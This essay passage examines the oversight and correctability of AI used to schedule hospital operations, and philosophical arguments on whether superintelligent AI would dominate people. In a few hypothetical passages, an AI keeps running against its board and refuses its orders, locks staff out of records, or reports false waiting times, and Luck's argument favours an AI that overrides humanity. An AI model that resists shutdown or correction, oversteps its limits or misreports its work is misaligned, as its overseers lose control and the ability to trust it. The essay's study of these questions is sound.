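The comparison with doctors also favours AI in some ways. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, while copying a program may take a few minutes. A hospital may also be able to return software to an earlier version, which it can't do with a surgeon. OpenAI rolled back a model with hundreds of millions of users in about a day.

A hospital can also test an AI system in ways it could not test a person. It can run a copy on 10,000 past cases, then change one detail in each and see whether the answers change. A triage nurse would notice the repeated cases and remember her earlier answers. If patients from remote districts get lower priority when everything else is the same, the board has found a fault without putting anybody at risk. The hospital can also have a new version make recommendations alongside the old one for a month before letting the new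 one act.

Faults can also show up sooner when one system handles many cases. Suppose a subtle mistake becomes visible in the statistics only after 500 similar operations. A surgeon who does 50 a year needs ten years to do that many, and might retire before anyone notices. A system that plans 5,000 a year reaches 500 in about five weeks, so a hospital that checks the results could find the mistake much earlier.

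When the advice on babies' sleeping positions finally changed, doctors, midwives and grandparents all had to hear about the change and believe it. If a medical AI were giving the old advice, its developer could correct it for every user overnight.

Customers may also have more ways to leave an AI vendor than to leave a power grid or a state. Several companies sell capable AI, and some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that customers can run a copy on their own computers. Customers can keep using that copy even if the vendor goes bankrupt or is sold.

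A corrigible AI has no career to protect. Doctors sometimes defend colleagues who should have stopped practising, and ministers usually want to stay in office. An AI that really accepts correction wouldn't contest a hospital's decision to remove it or ask others to vouch for it, though its vendor might do both.

These large advantages make some flaws much easier to correct in an AI system than in a person. They work best when somebody has noticed the fault and kept a version without it. But they come from the same copying that makes failures widespread. Suppose each of a hospital's 100 doctors has a 1% chance of turning out to be dangerous in any year, and their colleagues can cover for up to five at a time. If the doctors fail independently, the hospital will be short of cover in about one year in 1,900. If one AI system with the same 1% chance does all their work, the hospital will be short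 of cover in one year in 100, unless it can correct the system quickly.

Rival suppliers may not be independent either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors involved in AI. It explains that a few suppliers of chips, computing or models can become chokepoints, so that a local problem spreads to everyone who relies on them. The data leave out private deals, so a hospital that checked the map could still miss a supplier that both its main system and its backup depend on. The hospital would do better to ask both vendors which suppliers they depend on and put the answers in the contracts.

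### When overseers can't judge the work

Nearly all the checks on doctors, utilities and states require somebody who can tell good work from bad. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that the people who oversee an institution can roughly follow what it does. An AI far more capable than people at nearly everything would break that assumption, even if it were trying to do its job properly.

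Rost uses central banks to show how oversight normally survives a gap in expertise. Politicians hand control of interest rates to economists who know much more about the subject, but the politicians can still read the bank's published reasons, question its officials and eventually replace its leaders. These checks are fairly independent, so if the published reasons are obscure, politicians can still see whether inflation is near its target, ask their own economists and appoint somebody else.

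Rost argues that the checks fail together when the AI is far more capable than its overseers. Overseers who can't evaluate the AI's reasons can't evaluate its answers to their questions either, and they won't know when to punish it or whether the punishment worked. If three checks each catch 70% of serious faults and fail independently, only 2.7% of those faults get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the checks all depend on the same missing ability and miss the same faults, 30% get past, even though the organisation chart looks the same.

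One objection is that people often judge experts by results. A passenger can tell that an airline's planes land safely without understanding aerodynamics. Rost accepts that this can work where outcomes are clear, and suggests limiting a very capable AI's authority to such areas. But judging by results gets harder if the AI's own decisions change those results, or if only the AI can tell whether the chosen measures still capture what people care about. For instance, the scheduling system that wrongly put quick operations first would have excellent average waiting times.

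Another reply is to have AI systems check one another. Rost studied a single system and says that several with different goals might change the conclusions. Such checking seems promising for finding faults, provided the systems don't share them. People would still need a way to decide between the systems when they disagree. They might ask each system for predictions they can check later, such as how many patients will return within a month.

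Rost also considers whether the result was built in from the start, since the tests come from democratic theories that require people to understand and contest how they are governed. Existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't reject everything. Someone who cares only about good outcomes could still reject some of the tests, but they would still have to judge whether the outcomes are good.

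Hospital scheduling is easier for people to check than superintelligent government would be, because a trained scheduler can read a theatre list and spot many of its problems. Checking can become harder, though, if the system improves or the hospital dismisses the people who understand the work.

### Building the missing precautions

Many existing checks carry over to AI with little change. Courts can hold vendors liable, and independent inspectors can test systems before hospitals use them. Regulators can require exit plans, as the European Union does for banks. Hospitals can introduce updates on one ward before the rest.

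Independent failure doesn't carry over to AI systems automatically, so people would have to build it in. A region could ask its hospitals not to rely on one model for all emergency work, or require a fallback from a supplier with a different model and computing service. This costs more, and the second system may be slightly worse. That weakness may not matter much, because the second system is mainly valuable on the few days when the first is unsafe.

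If a vendor fails, someone also needs to take over, as administrators did at Bulb. The vendor could leave a working copy of its system with a third party that is allowed to run it if the company collapses. This would protect patients from a bankruptcy, but the copy would have any flaws already in the original.

Time limits could help boards reconsider an arrangement before it becomes permanent. Rost describes how ancient Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. A hospital could let an AI contract lapse unless its board votes to renew it. But a board with no alternative will renew whatever it is offered, so the hospital should run its essential services on its fallback system for a week before the vote.

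A provider's need for its users is the hardest precaution to reproduce with AI. Software doesn't need patients, but a hospital can give the vendor a reason to keep the hospital able to leave. The contract could hold back a tenth of the annual fee until the hospital has completed a week without the system. The vendor would then earn more by writing clear handover files and keeping the hospital's staff in practice.

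## Whether unused power over dependent people is a harm

Backups, exit plans and penalties protect people in case a provider fails them or turns against them. Some philosophers hold that dependence can injure people even if neither happens, because living at another's mercy is itself an injury. They therefore reject the divergence view's first premise, that power over people harms them only if somebody uses it against their interests.

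### The kindly slave-owner

Their usual example is a slave whose kind owner never interferes and lets him work, marry and travel as he pleases. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that this slave isn't free, even though nobody gets in his way, because he does what he likes only with his owner's permission. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires not only open doors but also "that there be no doorkeeper" who can close them with little difficulty or penalty.

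Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere at will in her choices. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The power matters most when it covers basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. A person can be dominated without being afraid. On Pettit's account, a woman who learns only years later that somebody had such power over her was not fully free at the time.

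Pettit first called such power "arbitrary". In *Republicanism* (1997), he counted interference as arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judged them. The word can mislead, since the slave-owner may have excellent reasons for everything he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that domination depends on who can check the power, not on how well its holder uses it. A tax interferes with people's choices, but it needn't dominate them if they have enough control over the government that sets it. Likewise, a friend who keeps the key to an alcoholic's drinks cupboard, and returns it when he asks, doesn't dominate him.

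The slave example may be weaker evidence than it seems. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery "heavily overdetermined", meaning that it is wrong for many reasons. Someone who holds the divergence view could say that people pity this slave because his owner might turn cruel or sell him. If the owner certainly never would, and the slave would go free when the owner died, he would still need his owner's permission to live as he does, and many people would want to be released from that. But it is hard to say how much he would give up for his release if he had nothing to fear.

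### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. Something dominates them if it can interfere in their choices without their control, whether or not it ever wants to.
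3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it can do.
5. So even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, and they would not be free.

Sparrow compares people in this position to pets, who may have the run of the house but only because their owners allow it.

Sparrow considers several ways in which an AI's friendliness might help. The AI might act only in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator who does the same is still a dictator. It might also consult people first and then do what they ask. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people who remain unconvinced can stop it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

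Sparrow's hardest case is an AI that was certain never to turn unfriendly. He admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but he holds that people would still be unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to, and he doubts that anyone could build in such a limit. He also warns that locking in an AI's motives would make matters worse if the AI was wrong about people's interests. This remedy for domination could therefore make the AI harder to correct.

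Corrigibility has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that self-restraint reduces domination only if it disables the powerful person as a deep-seated neurosis would. On this view, a superintelligent AI that accepted shutdown only because it was disposed to would resemble an owner who has promised to free his slaves on request. The comparison isn't exact, because developers would have created the AI's disposition and might be able to inspect it, which no slave can do with his owner's. But inspection helps only if people could see that the disposition was failing and still do something about it.

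### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would leave people less free, but doubts that this would necessarily be bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could prevent it. Yet some people, including some nonbelievers, would like such a God to exist. If they aren't mistaken, people shouldn't want complete freedom from domination.

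Luck then compares two futures. In both, people use a friendly AI's inventions to become rich and decadent, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks it is better for the AI to stop them, even though this AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have alongside something that would interfere only when interfering was right.

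The example shows that someone should be able to prevent an atrocity, but not that the power to do so has to be uncontrolled. Police can stop a murder and still answer to a court. Luck's story avoids this objection by making humanity as a whole guilty, so that any human check on the AI would be held by the guilty. That could happen, but for most wrongs there are innocent people who could hold the power and answer for how they use it.

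Luck also draws on Anca Gheaus's argument that parents can't care for their children properly without dominating them to some extent. He grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow out of their dependence, whereas people who depend on an AI may become less and less able to manage without it. Luck is not confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. His reply shows only that domination could be worth accepting, not that it would be.

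### The hospital, and a case with an easy way out

Sparrow's third premise is false of the hospital's software, because the board can switch it off, though the consequences would be severe. Suppose instead that the system could keep running whatever the board did. The board tells it to put patients from remote districts last because they cost more to treat, and it refuses. Sparrow's argument implies that the system dominates the hospital, and would do so even if it had never refused anything. Luck's argument implies that this may be acceptable, since the system interferes only for good reasons. Both could be right. But a health ministry could also overrule the board, and the board could challenge the ministry in court. The patients would then be equally well protected, by a power that somebody controls.

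Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to a woman who lets an AI assistant run her diary but could take the job back in an afternoon, so her case doesn't need Luck's reply. If the assistant moves a dentist's appointment against her wishes, she can move it back and stop using the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Lovett, another theorist of domination, argued in 2010 that people who can easily leave a relationship probably depend on it too little for domination to occur. The neighbouring hospital network, whose schedulers can take over within two days, is in a similar position.

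A dependent person has to be able to leave without anyone's permission. A superintelligent AI might hand back control whenever anyone asked, which would make the arrangement very easy to reverse in practice. But if people could take back control only because the AI allowed it, they would still be pets in Sparrow's sense.

### Kolodny's challenge and Pettit's answer

Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit misdescribes what is wrong with slavery, and that the slave's real complaint is about being another person's inferior. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2024), a short account of his 2023 book of the same name, traces much political feeling to unease about inequality between people more than to concern for individual freedom.

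One of his main objections is that domination, as Pettit defines it, would be everywhere. Any group of strangers could gang up on someone if they all wanted to. A state that could protect her from them could also interfere with her, and citizens who could keep the state in check could together interfere with her too. If all of this counts as unfreedom, nobody has ever been free, and the objection that AI would dominate people is not special to AI.

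Other critics make the same point about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "gentle giant", who could overpower his neighbours but never would, and the caregiver who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One reply is that a caregiver who would go to prison for this can't do it at will. That seems right when somebody would notice the harm, but laws against murder did little to protect Shipman's patients while nobody suspected him.

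Pettit answers the point about strangers by distinguishing power that an agent already has from power that an agent might come to have. A gang that could form is only a risk, and should worry us in proportion to its probability. But racists in a café already have power over a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back him. Citizens who keep a government in check have ready-made plans for voting, suing and protesting, but no joint plan for persecuting one person. Pettit compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no way to organise an attack on cyclists.

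The distinction is useful for the hospital. The vendor has power over it now because it can change the software tonight, whereas a drug distributor that might buy the vendor next year is a risk. But Pettit's answer relies on strangers finding it hard to organise, which may not hold for copies of an AI model, since a single update could give ten thousand of them the same instruction.

Another answer to Kolodny is that domination requires more than the ability to interfere. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force against Dorothea Gädeke's account, which ties domination to social structures. In one of Gädeke's cases, an escaped slave robs an elderly slave-owner. The robber briefly has power over the owner, but the law and customs of their society still favour the owner, so the robber doesn't dominate him.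 By similar reasoning, a hacker who seized the hospital's software for one night might not dominate the hospital, while a vendor whose control rested on law and contracts could.

Kolodny's own account has different implications for AI. He holds that only a human being can be another's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. Presumably nobody could be a computer program's inferior either. People could still be inferior to the program's owners, just as Kolodny thinks they can be inferior to the officials who make a state's decisions. He considers unequal power less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape, so by his standard the neighbouring network's arrangement is better than the dependent network's.

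Pettit thinks this standard is too weak. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife, Nora, under the law and customs of the time. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, Nora would no longer be subordinate in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her. Someone who holds the divergence view might welcome a standard that goodwill can satisfy, but the people who control the AI would need to have that goodwill, and aligning the AI's aims doesn't give it to them.

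### When the power to withdraw becomes the power to interfere

Dependence alone is not domination. Pettit avoids calling the freedom he has in mind "independence" because the word suggests self-sufficiency. Farmers depend on rain, but rain has no will, so it cannot dominate them. People depend on bakers, but customers would soon switch to another shop if their baker told them how to vote.

A provider's power to withdraw its service is different from the power to interfere at will, but a threat can turn the first into the second. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer can fire a worker for speaking for or against the government. The employer can only take away the job, but being able to do that at will gives the employer power over what the worker says.

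The vendor could have the same kind of power over hospitals. Suppose it threatens to cut off any hospital whose doctors publish the system's errors, and publishing them is worth $30 million to each network, mostly in harm prevented. Losing the system would cost the dependent network $80 million, so it gives in. Its neighbour would lose only $10 million, so it refuses. Each has to believe that the vendor would carry out the threat, even though it would lose a customer. The withdrawal cost therefore also limits how much a vendor can make a hospital give up. The vendor may not have to make the threat if doctors guess what would annoy it and keep quiet.

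On Pettit's account, the power to withdraw a service amounts to a power to interfere at will when all of these hold:

- The user has no viable alternative and can't bear to lose the service.
- The provider can cut off one user while serving the rest, so it can attach conditions to what that user does.
- No contract, regulator or court would make the provider pay for doing so.
- The provider knows that it can do this, since Pettit thinks an agent unaware of its power can't really use it.

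A vendor that can only shut down entirely, after a year's notice, may do the hospital a lot of harm but can't steer its decisions. A law against cutting off customers for criticism would still let the vendor quit the market, but would stop it from threatening to cut off critics.

Tom O'Shea worries that this focus on interference misses some of the power people hold in medical care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a patient with limited mobility whom nobody will drive to treatment. Nobody threatens her or takes anything from her, but she is at the mercy of whoever could help. If she is entitled to the transport, refusing it can count as interference, because it leaves her with worse choices than she has a right to. If she isn't entitled to it, Pettit's definition may miss a real complaint.

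An AI system that runs a hospital's operations also has more direct ways to interfere. It could leave a surgeon off every list or give the board false waiting times, removing or misrepresenting options without any threat. Philosophers disagree about whether software can dominate anyone. According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think it can't, because algorithms have no will. They think replacing officials' discretion with algorithms could even reduce domination, though they accept that an algorithm may transmit its creators' will. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of them. A capable AI agent could qualify. Ordinary scheduling software probably doesn't represent its own power, so for now the hospital's complaint is against the vendor.

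### Safety or freedom

Pettit separates the worry that somebody might use their power badly from the worry that they have it at all. If a developer made misalignment less likely, the dependent network would be safer, but the vendor could threaten it just as effectively as before. Making misalignment impossible would remove the safety concern about it but not the complaint about freedom and status.

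Calling unused power a safety concern hides a disagreement about values. Someone who cares only about what happens to patients can consistently say that power nobody will ever use does patients no harm. But concern about patients and concern about power overlap in practice, because faults are harder to find when doctors are afraid to publish errors.

The two concerns also call for different remedies. Schedulers on call limit the harm from a flaw and weaken the vendor's threats. A backup like this may therefore address both concerns when a provider can only withdraw its service. It doesn't protect people from a system that can act against them directly and that they can't stop. For example, trained schedulers can't help a hospital if its AI system can lock them out of the records. Freedom would then require control over the AI itself, including the power to inspect, overrule and remove it.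 Rost adds that an override must not require abilities its intended users lack.

Whether people have an alternative also matters. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the limits developers build into an AI can in principle coerce its users, but that this depends crucially on background conditions. Having an alternative is plausibly one of them. If the software refused to schedule a lawful operation, the neighbouring network could schedule it by hand, but the dependent network could not, so the refusal would effectively ban the operation there.

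People who control the AI could also gain power over those who depend on it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a few people in control of an aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity could use it to take control of everyone else. On a much smaller scale, an off switch lets the hospital's board protect itself from the AI, but a patient whom the board wants to put last needs a way to appeal against the board.
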